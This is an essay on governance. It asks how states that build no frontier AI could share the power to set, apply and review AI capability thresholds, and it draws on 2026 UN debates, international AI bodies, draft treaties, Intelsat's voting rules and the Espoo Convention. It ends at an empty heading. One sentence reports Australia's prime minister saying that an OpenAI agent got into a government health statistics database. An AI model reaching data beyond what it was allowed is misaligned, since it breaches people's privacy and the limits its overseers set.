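# How states without frontier AI developers could share authority over AI capability thresholds

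## Capability thresholds and the powers that could be shared

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI model must have extra safeguards, or its developer may not train, use or release it. These thresholds apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies that build these models write most of the thresholds, and a few governments have begun to add their own rules. Most frontier AI comes from a handful of states, above all the United States and China. However, a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network could do damage anywhere, including in the large majority of countries where nobody builds frontier AI. Some of those countries now want a share of the decisions, and several argued for one at the United Nations in September 2026.

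### What a threshold measures

Biological weapons are one example. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with Californian and European Union law, sets three tiers of capability. A model reaches the second tier if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do using the tools available in 2021. The same model would probably look much less dangerous against a baseline of 2026, when capable models are widely available. A model reaches the third tier if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can run the whole process of engineering a biological threat through connected equipment with no human involved.

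The top level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a company policy that runs alongside the legal document, is "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws that a software maker does not yet know about) of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

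A compute threshold is instead based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards framework both use roughly 10²⁶ operations as a reference point, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished. The European Union's AI Act also relies partly on training compute. Anyone with access to the records can check a model's training compute, but it is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, explains in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, while some very large models have only harmless abilities. It recommends using compute as a first filter at most.

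A risk threshold sets the probability at which a given level of harm becomes unacceptable. Aviation has long used such thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a workshop held by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, cites the American rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Aviation regulators can write such a rule because they have decades of accident data, which frontier AI lacks. OpenAI's governance framework counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm, but does not set a maximum acceptable probability for one.

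Capability thresholds have become the most common type in company frameworks, largely because testers can measure an ability more easily than a probability of disaster, and because an ability is a better indicator of danger than a count of operations. Some experts include the required safeguards in their definition of a capability threshold, and some reserve the term "red line" for an ability that is unacceptable regardless of the safeguards.

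### Who decides now

Several governments have rules that touch on thresholds, but few of them decide what level of capability counts as dangerous. Besides the South Korean and Chinese measures, GCSP lists an American executive order of June 2026 that sets up voluntary government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release and rejects mandatory licensing. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, and New York gives them about 72 hours to do so. No international body has binding power over any threshold. On 23 November 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still urging member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported from a summit in Barbados.

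OpenAI's handling of its Astra model, beginning in August 2026, showed what this leaves to companies. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. By 18 August, OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level. It released the model two days later with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

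That sequence contains six separate powers, which together make up threshold authority.

| Power | What its holder does | Who exercised it for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving information | Learns that a model is near or past a threshold, and on what evidence | OpenAI; the US administration, by courtesy; everyone else, through a public post |
| Proposing a threshold | Puts a new or changed threshold up for decision | OpenAI |
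| Defining it | Fixes the wording, the baseline and the level | OpenAI |
| Determining a crossing | Makes the formal finding, or determination, about a particular model | OpenAI, with advice from experts |
| Deciding the consequence | Requires safeguards, a pause or a ban, or permits release | OpenAI |
| Reviewing the decision | Confirms, changes or ends it afterwards | OpenAI, which replaced its provisional finding with a firm one |

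OpenAI's own account suggests that the fourth power, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, requires judgment even after somebody has exercised the third. Its governance framework describes this decision as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. Tests can help to rule out a crossing, but a high score does not prove one, and OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold simply because it could not show otherwise. Two honest assessors could therefore disagree even if they used the same definition and the same test results.

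OpenAI chose the more demanding classification in the Astra case, and nothing suggests that it bent its rule to suit itself, but the structural problem of a company setting its own thresholds remains. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in late 2024. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They pointed to conflicts of interest, since a company may underestimate a risk, deliberately or otherwise, to stay below a threshold. The survey asked about types of institution, so it doesn't show whether the same experts would give a vote to a state without frontier developers, such as Barbados.

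A state can hold each of the six powers as a voice, a vote or a veto. *Voice* is the right to receive information, to speak and perhaps to get a reasoned answer, while others decide. A *vote* counts towards the outcome under some rule for combining votes, although the state may still lose. A *veto* allows one member, or one group of members, to stop a decision whatever the rest prefer. A state's strength can differ from one power to another. For example, it might vote on the definition of a biological threshold, have only a voice when assessors judge a particular model, and hold no veto. Saying that a country should have "a say" in AI thresholds therefore doesn't specify which powers it would hold or how strong they would be.

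### States that build no frontier AI

"Non-developing state" here means a state where no frontier AI is built, whether it is rich or poor. These states vary widely. Norway has about 5.6 million people and one of the largest sovereign wealth funds in the world. Kenya has roughly ten times Norway's population and a small fraction of its income per person. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people. Norway could plausibly staff its own team of model evaluators, while Barbados would struggle to do so. But a small state can still have diplomatic influence, as Barbados showed when it hosted the November summit on AI safety with the UN.

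Many of these states already depend on AI. Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026) reports that Tonga is bringing AI tools into its government services, and that AI monitoring helped Kiribati recover about $2 million in illegal fishing fines. Kanni Wignaraja of the UN Development Programme called these real wins, but "within a system the Pacific did not design". A capability threshold may keep useful models from these states as well as dangerous ones.

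The group of states without frontier developers can also change. President Emmanuel Macron wants France to take part in the frontier race, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), and India intends to build its own models. Any institution that reserved places for these states would need a rule for deciding when a member no longer qualified.

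### Arguments for and against sharing

The most common argument for sharing is that the harm crosses borders. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council on 23 September that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI. Australia's prime minister gave an example the same day, revealing that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics, an incident mentioned in Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The case is good evidence that Australia is exposed to these risks, but it is unclear whether a share in threshold decisions would have prevented the breach.

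A second argument rests on consent. Guterres holds that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). The argument has more force because thresholds are not purely technical. Participants in the UK and OECD workshop acknowledged that setting one means deciding how safe is safe enough, which depends on values. Experts can help estimate the chance that a model enables an epidemic, but their expertise cannot settle what chance people in Nairobi ought to accept in return for benefits that may go largely to others.

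A more practical argument concerns compliance. People can use a model, copy it or run it in a data centre far from where it was trained, so a threshold may need enforcement in many countries. Governments are more likely to enforce rules that they helped to write. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, came close to this argument when he warned against fragmented governance and asked for forums with universal participation (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). For AI, the claim about enforcement is still a prediction, because no shared threshold exists.

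The first objection to sharing authority is that diplomacy is too slow. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, commented on an earlier Security Council debate that AI evolves faster than diplomatic consensus can form. Astra went from a first warning to public release in 27 days, and many international bodies take longer than that to agree on an agenda.

Sharing authority also raises a secrecy problem. Evidence that a model has crossed a biological or cyber threshold may partly explain how to carry out an attack, and every additional recipient could leak it. OpenAI notes in its governance framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. On this view, a council of many states would either decide without seeing the evidence or put the evidence at risk.

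A related concern is that a government without evaluators, computing power or access to the model cannot easily judge a contested test result, and may end up following whichever powerful state briefs it. A sceptic would therefore leave the decision with those who already have the capacity to make it. UN officials instead see a reason to build that capacity in other countries. The Barbados summit aimed to narrow the gap between the risks and many countries' capacity to deal with them, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

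Finally, critics fear capture, in which a body with power over AI comes to serve whoever controls it. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected that government control of innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". The American objection is broader. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and President Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Advocates of sharing authority also worry about capture, but they see it in the present arrangement, where companies judge their own products.

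These objections are stronger for some of the six powers than for others. The version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI applied to Astra dates from April 2025, nearly 16 months before the first warning. Even a slow international body could have debated the definition of "Critical" in that time, and could have done so publicly, because OpenAI publishes the wording. The determination took 25 days and relied on test evidence that the company had good reason to keep secret. The need for speed and secrecy is therefore a strong objection to a wide vote on whether a particular model has crossed a threshold, but a much weaker objection to a wide vote on where to set the threshold. The objection about competence also seems much weaker for setting thresholds, at least where the dispute is about acceptable risk.

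### What governments said at the UN in September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's general debate, according to a count cited by the Center on International Cooperation. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of governments outside the Western AI powers and China.

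Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued on 24 September that a technology that will affect every state needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive norms they had no adequate part in creating, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Her prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, connected AI infrastructure with critical minerals such as cobalt, which the industry needs and which a country without AI laboratories may still supply.

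Pakistan took a middle position. Dar said his government takes seriously the calls to slow frontier AI development, and that decisions about the risks cannot rest with "a handful of companies or capitals". But he also warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He meant that a few states might set the pace for themselves and use restrictions to hold everyone else back.

Other governments objected to a risk-first approach. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Vice President Kashim Shettima of Nigeria said on behalf of President Bola Tinubu, though he granted that people could use AI to wage war. Milei promised that Argentina would not regulate preemptively and would limit the liability of companies operating with AI agents. India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and deployment strategies.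 His position leaves room for common thresholds but is hard to reconcile with any that would stop India from building models. Norway, by contrast, had joined Finland in launching the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models to seek testing before deployment.

These lines from speeches do not show how any of these governments would vote on, say, the baseline for a biological threshold. They do make it hard to treat states without frontier developers as one bloc, or to assume that giving them a larger share of authority would mean stricter rules. Pakistan might well use a vote to loosen a threshold that kept useful models from its own researchers. Governments on the same continent also differ. South Africa told the Assembly that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules, while Nigeria warned against paranoia on the same day, so a diplomat who held one seat for both would have to choose which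 position to represent.

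## The AI bodies and treaty drafts of 2023 to 2026

Governments have been building international AI bodies while arguing about who should have a say in them. Since 2024 they have set up a network of testing institutes, two UN bodies and an organisation based in Shanghai. In the autumn of 2026, two groups of leaders also published declarations on frontier models. States without frontier developers take part in all of these, but none of the bodies can determine that a model has crossed a threshold or make a company act on that finding. Since 2023 researchers have proposed stronger institutions, including some that could ban large training runs, but they have often described what these institutions would control in more detail than how their members would vote.

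### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance with a single resolution in August 2025. According to a UN summary of the meeting, their purpose is to promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides, which is quite different from judging dangerous models. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. The UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a draft from the month before, already contained this limit. Excluding military AI could complicate any discussion of cyber thresholds, since the same model can find software flaws for a hospital's defenders and for an army.

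The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals and do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and proposes a list to the General Assembly, which appoints them. He has to consider expertise, geography and gender, and he can choose no more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation. Americans and Chinese can therefore hold at most four of the 40 places between them. The cap guarantees that most members come from other countries, but it doesn't guarantee any particular country a place.

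Governments do vote on the list of panel members. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States objected strongly, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). A large majority of states without frontier developers outvoted a frontier state because every state has one vote in the Assembly and none has a veto. However, they were only choosing the people who would write a report. The Assembly could pass a resolution on a biological threshold under the same rule, but it would be a recommendation that neither the United States nor OpenAI would have to follow.

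The panel's main task is to write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. This gives states a little of the first of the six powers, receiving information. The panel works from existing research and has no right to demand a company's test results, so in a case like Astra it might learn no more than the public did. It could still affect how others define thresholds. For example, if the panel reported that a novice in 2026 could already do much more with ordinary tools than a novice in 2021, a government that disliked OpenAI's baseline for biological threats could cite the report as an independent source, although it would still need a forum in which to make its case.

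The website of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance describes it as a platform where all governments, along with companies, academics and civil society, discuss cooperation and share what they have learned, and where every country has "a seat at the table". The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the preparations for the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, under a rule that pairs a developing country with a developed one. The proposed themes included access to computing power and open-source models as well as safety.

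The Dialogue doesn't write rules, and its formal result is a summary by the co-chairs. Barbados can use it to argue that a threshold is too loose, and Nigeria can reply that it is too strict. But no company or frontier state has a duty to answer them, so the Dialogue gives them a weak voice. It falls short of what Mia Mottley asked for, which was rules that every state has had the opportunity to shape.

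### The network of testing institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is much smaller and works more directly with the evidence. Its participants are mostly public testing bodies, which compare methods and run joint tests. The ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025. The network makes no determinations, because its participants cooperate by agreement and each answers to its own government.

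Kenya was the network's only African founder, and its membership may matter more than it appears to. OpenAI's second biological tier depends on how much a model helps a novice. Applying that definition requires deciding who counts as a novice, how long the test lasts, and how much better people with the model must do than people without it. An institute that helps write such protocols has some influence over where the threshold falls in practice, even without a vote on its wording. It can also notice problems that others would miss. In one of its 2025 joint exercises, the network tested models' safeguards in ten languages, including Swahili, which few American test teams would have made a top priority.

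This kind of influence requires people who can do the work. Norway could probably supply them if it joined, but Barbados would find it much harder, and a seat at the network's meetings wouldn't by itself solve that.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China, which was not among the network's founders, has set up its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included 12 states from Asia, 10 from Africa, three from Latin America (Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela) and three from Europe (Belarus, Russia and Serbia), according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign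 Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July.

States signed the organisation's founding agreement much faster than they ratified it. The organisation had 38 founding members by 9 November, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). China, the first to ratify, did so by a legislative vote on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 18 November 2026).

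Most of the members build no frontier AI, so a rule of one vote each would put China in a small minority. It is less clear whether the organisation has such a rule. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), a report for Xinhua, lists organs, decision procedures and membership among the subjects of the agreement but does not give the voting rule. It mentions sovereign equality and consultation as principles. These are equally compatible with majority voting, under which the other members could outvote China much as the General Assembly outvoted the United States, and with consensus, under which any member, including China or Laos, could block a decision.

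The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization may not matter much for capability thresholds at present. 孙 and 周 describe it as a platform for exchange and cooperation that will not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. Its first priority is capacity building, through training, technical cooperation and joint research, so that developing countries benefit from AI. Its closest function to threshold authority is harmonising technical standards, which is listed in RCC's notice *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). RCC is a communications body whose members include Russia and several Central Asian states. The standards could one day include a test for dangerous capabilities, but they could just as easily be limited to matters such as file formats.

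Pakistan's decision to sign is understandable. Its foreign minister worried that safety rules would become "a new form of gatekeeping", and the Shanghai organisation offers technology with few restrictions. But Pakistan doesn't appear to get any say over a dangerous model, whether a company in California or Hangzhou built it.

The two frontier states, the United States and China, have also backed different bodies. The United States helped found the testing network and opposed the appointment of the UN panel. China leads the Shanghai organisation, which the United States has not joined. The Global Dialogue is open to both but has the least to decide.

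### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

Norway and Finland proposed something closer to threshold authority in September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatures, from 20 states and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also urge UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

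That last request leaves most of the important choices open. "Set standards" could include defining the thresholds themselves, and "enable verification" could give member states more evidence than a company chooses to publish. But someone must determine that a threshold has been crossed before anyone can convene a meeting about it, and the signatories did not specify who would do so. They also did not specify whether the assembled states could order a pause or would only be informed of the crossing.

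Timing would matter too. An institution that convened states at OpenAI's first warning about Astra would have had nearly four weeks before the release, while one that waited for the firm designation would have had two days, barely enough time for ministers to arrive.

Most of the governments that signed would gain from such an institution, because at present they have no formal part in threshold decisions. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France and India did not sign on 21 September. More than half of the signatory states were European. Kenya and South Africa signed, but no government from Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands did. Barbados was therefore absent, despite Mottley's speech three days later. The statement remained open to further endorsements, so governments that were absent on the first day had not necessarily refused. The blocs also overlap, since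 Kazakhstan signed both the Call and the Shanghai agreement.

The Paris Declaration of 9 November included companies as signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. The governments of the United States and China were again absent.

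The Paris signatories mostly offer information. They agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, with a public repository. Developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to maintain ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. The signatories also recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control.

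This could be an improvement for Sierra Leone, which would be able to compare published results without running its own laboratory. But the most important evidence about a biological threshold is likely to be sensitive, and the declaration creates no body to settle disputes over what counts as sensitive. Its signatories also tied compliance to standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. Sierra Leone's authorities can regulate what companies do in Sierra Leone, but they would have little control over a training run in Texas. The government with the most control over such a run has not signed the declaration.

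The declaration does mention cross-border harm, in connection with legal responsibility for large-scale damage. A workable liability rule could help a country recover its losses after an accident, and might make developers more careful beforehand, but it wouldn't give that country a say in whether to take the risk. The signatories made no commitment on institutions beyond agreeing to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. France and the United Kingdom signed the declaration, although they had not signed the Call in September.

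| Body or text | Who takes part | How they decide | Powers over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 individuals, at most two of any nationality | The General Assembly appoints members, with one vote per state | Informs states from existing research |
| Global Dialogue | All governments, with companies and civil society | Discussion, followed by a summary from the co-chairs | Voice only |
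| Measurement network | Institutes from ten founding members, including Kenya | Agreement among the institutes | Influence on test methods |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding states, including China | The agreement has a decision procedure, which Xinhua's reports do not describe | None announced; possible role in technical standards |
| Call for Control | 20 states and the European Commission at launch | No institution exists yet | Proposes standard-setting, verification and meetings after a crossing |
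| Paris Declaration | Nine states and nine companies | Voluntary commitments | Shared information and evaluation methods |

### Proposals for stronger institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert agreement about opportunities and risks, much as the UN panel now tries to. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set international standards, help governments adopt them, and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would provide access to advanced AI for countries that lack it. An AI Safety Project would bring together researchers and computing power for work on safety.

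The governance organisation would hold most of the authority over thresholds because it would write the standards. The Collaborative would provide access to useful models, which matters greatly to Nigeria and Pakistan. A government could therefore have influence in one body and almost none in another. The paper compares the four bodies' functions and obstacles but does not propose voting rules for any of them, including votes for states without frontier developers or vetoes for frontier states.

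Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. Its main provision would ban developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. States would define the threshold by negotiating that amount, and each would decide for itself whether to accept it. Determining whether a system had crossed the threshold would then be comparatively simple, because it would involve checking records and require much less judgment than OpenAI's "holistic" assessments.

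As algorithms improve, a cap that seems safe in one year may be too high a few years later, so somebody needs the power to revise it. Requiring unanimous agreement to amend the treaty would give every member a veto. Revision by a small technical body would be faster, but most members would have little say in the decision. Miotti and Wasil also leave the agency that would enforce the cap to further negotiations. A state without frontier developers that signed such a treaty to get the cap would still have to bargain over its place in the agency.

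In a paper on four institutions for governing and developing frontier AI, Belfield (2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor countries' frontier AI regulation. A separate agreement would bar a state from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified its regulation. This would affect many states that build no frontier AI. A country that only wanted chips for a data centre would still need certification, even if it had no frontier industry to regulate.

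Whether that is fair depends partly on who controls the certificates. Belfield's comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests one possible answer. The atomic agency's board has 35 members. The outgoing board designates 13, largely for their advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22. Each board member has one vote and no veto. An AI agency with the same structure would guarantee places to the United States and China but would let a majority outvote them. However, Belfield's design centres on certification and chip controls, and would also work with a board that gave other states much less power.

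*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most restrictive of these drafts. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level that South Korea and China use as a reference point, and would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Chip clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. A university in Nairobi could own a cluster of that size, so inspectors would have reason to visit countries far from the frontier. The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence.

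Scher and colleagues base the agreement on a coalition led by the United States and China. Leading it would not in itself give either country a formal veto, but the coalition could hardly begin or continue without both. Other countries would gain protection from a race they cannot stop on their own, and would keep access to current AI. In exchange, they would accept limits whose starting point the United States and China had probably settled between themselves. This may be a good bargain for Barbados if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe, but India would give up much more because it intends to build its own models.

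### Intelsat and votes in proportion to investment

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, considers how several countries might jointly build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). It suggests modelling the project on Intelsat, the consortium that governments formed in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States dominated satellite technology at the time but wanted other countries as partners and customers, and an American-led AI project would be in roughly the same position.

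Intelsat gave its members votes in proportion to their share of the investment. At first the United States had 61% of the votes, the countries of Western Europe had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them. An important decision needed the largest member's votes plus at least another 12.5 percentage points, or 73.5% in all. The United States therefore needed support from other members, who together had only 39% and could pass nothing important without it.

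Western Europe could also block a decision if its governments stayed together, because the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan had only 69.5% combined. But the founders had agreed that on certain matters the extra margin would fall from 12.5 points to 8.5 if the members had not reached a decision within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the United States could then go ahead without Western Europe if it persuaded all three.

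Poorer countries had little weight in this system. The founders allowed later members to take up to 17% of the total, reducing everyone else's share proportionally. Even if later members took all of it, the United States would still have about 50.6% of the votes, down from 61%. A country also needed a share of at least 1.5% for a seat on the governing committee, although countries could pool their shares to reach it.

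The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, were more favorable to smaller members. They tied each member's investment share to its use of the satellites and limited any single member of the new board to 40% of the votes. The board could approve an important decision with the support of at least four governors who held two-thirds of the votes, or of all but three governors regardless of their shares. A large investor could therefore lose if almost everyone else disagreed with it. Groups of at least five countries from the same region could also claim a governor however little they had invested, up to five such governors in total. An assembly also gave each state one vote, but the board managed the system.

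The change from 1964 to 1973 shows that the basis for allocating votes matters a great deal. If votes in an AI project were proportional to spending on training, the United States would hold most of them. Norway could use its wealth fund to buy a modest share, and Barbados could buy almost nothing. If votes were proportional to use of the models, populous countries such as India and Nigeria would gain votes as their use grew. Neither basis measures how exposed a country is to a biological or cyber attack, and a country that invests nothing in a dangerous model can still be harmed by it. Ignoring exposure hardly mattered for satellites, because a member that paid more for the system had a reasonable claim to more control over its costs and contracts.

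The joint project that Forethought describes would also have a conflict of interest. It would build AI, and the board deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold would represent the governments that had paid for the model and hoped to profit from it. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues objected to companies setting thresholds alone for much the same reason. A joint project might still be safer than several competing ones, but it would need reviewers with no stake in the result. States that had not invested would be natural candidates.

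| Proposal | What it would control | States without frontier developers | Frontier states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Expertise, standards, access and safety research, in four separate bodies | No voting rule proposed | No veto proposed |
| Miotti and Wasil | A global cap on training computation | Consent to the treaty; a role in the agency is left to negotiation | Can refuse the treaty |
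| Belfield | National rules, certified as a condition of importing chips | Would need certificates; a board like the atomic agency's would include elected states with votes | No veto on such a board |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, chips and some research | Would join a coalition that others lead | The United States and China have a practical veto |
| Forethought, on the Intelsat model | A joint project to build AI | Votes in proportion to investment or use | The United States had a veto under the 1964 rules |

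Only the Intelsat rules of 1964 gave the United States a veto through the way votes were counted. Under the draft treaties, a veto would come mainly from a state's right to stay out or, under most treaties, to withdraw. Every country has that right, but refusal by the United States or China would leave much of the world's frontier AI outside the regime, whereas refusal by Barbados would barely affect it. A few states without frontier developers have more to bargain with. The United Arab Emirates hosts large data centres, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Democratic Republic of Congo has cobalt, as its prime minister reminded the General Assembly, although withholding it would hurt Congo's own income first.

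## Notice and consultation before a line is crossed: the Espoo Convention

States without frontier AI developers could, at a minimum, ask for a warning. A frontier state would tell other governments that a dangerous model was coming, hear their objections, and then decide for itself. The *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*, which governments signed in Espoo, Finland, in 1991, works in roughly this way. It requires a country that plans a large dam or an oil refinery to notify neighbours whose environment may suffer. Like a training run in Texas, such a project takes place in one country but creates some risk for others.

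### From first notice to final decision

A country has to notify others about a project only if the project is on the convention's list of activities and is likely to cause "a significant adverse transboundary impact". Some entries have numerical limits. For example, the list covers pulp and paper mills that produce at least 200 tonnes a day and inland waterways for vessels of more than 1,350 tonnes. The list is easy to apply, much like a compute threshold for AI. Judging the likely impact is harder, and the country planning the project makes that judgment first.

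The country planning a project must notify states that may be affected as early as possible, and no later than when it informs its own public. The first notice describes the project, any available information about its effects across the border, and the kind of decision the government may take, and it sets a reasonable deadline for a reply. If an affected state wants to take part, it later receives a full assessment, which covers alternatives to the project, the expected harm, ways to reduce that harm, the assumptions behind the predictions, and the gaps in knowledge. A government that received such an assessment of Astra would have learned both what OpenAI's testers found and what they could not establish.

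The two governments then discuss alternatives and possible safeguards within a period they agree on at the start. People in the affected area can also comment, and according to a United Nations brochure, their objections go to the authority that will make the decision.

The country planning the project still decides whether to go ahead. It must take "due account" of the assessment, the comments and the consultations, and it must send the affected state its decision with reasons. The affected state has no vote or veto, so a government that answers an objection carefully and then builds anyway has complied with Espoo. If important new information emerges before work starts, the affected state can ask for further talks about revising the decision.

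If a state receives no notice of a project that it believes will harm it, and the two governments cannot agree on whether significant harm is likely, it can take the question to an inquiry commission. Each government appoints one expert, and the two experts choose a president. The commission gives an opinion only on that question, but the opinion is close to a determination, and the affected state has as much influence over it as the state that wants to build.

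### The Bystroe canal

Ukraine began dredging the Bystroe branch of the Danube Delta in 2004 to open a shipping route to the Black Sea. It did not formally notify Romania, which shares the delta. According to an American diplomatic cable on Scoop, Ukraine argued that the Espoo Convention did not apply because the work was on Ukrainian territory. Romania asked for an inquiry, the first in the convention's history.

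The commission consisted of a Romanian, a Ukrainian and an independent expert. According to WWF, it concluded unanimously on 10 July 2006 that the canal was likely to have significant adverse effects across the border. Ukraine's appointee had therefore rejected the government's position, which makes the finding hard to dismiss as partisan. But the finding came about two years after the dredging began. The convention gives a commission two months to report, with a possible extension of two more, and this commission took over a year.

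Ukraine continued the project, and on 4 November 2006 a dredger returned to clear stretches of the canal that had silted up since 2004, according to Danube Watch's *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006). In May 2008 the parties to the convention, meeting in Bucharest, found that Ukraine had broken the convention's rules and warned it not to continue, according to Mediafax's *Espoo Convention* (2008). EPL, a group of Ukrainian environmental lawyers, later complained that dredging was continuing before the required assessment decision and consultations.

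The procedure was of some use. It gave Romania an authoritative finding, and Ukraine did eventually negotiate. In UNN's *Ukraine fulfills Romania's requirements for the construction of the Danube-Black Sea canal*, a Ukrainian minister spoke of correcting "the mistakes of the past" and said that Ukraine had met the environmental requirements. Even a late finding had some practical value, because the channel fills with silt unless somebody keeps dredging it. Late findings may be less useful for AI, because a finding can do very little two years after a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

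### The Pulp Mills judgment

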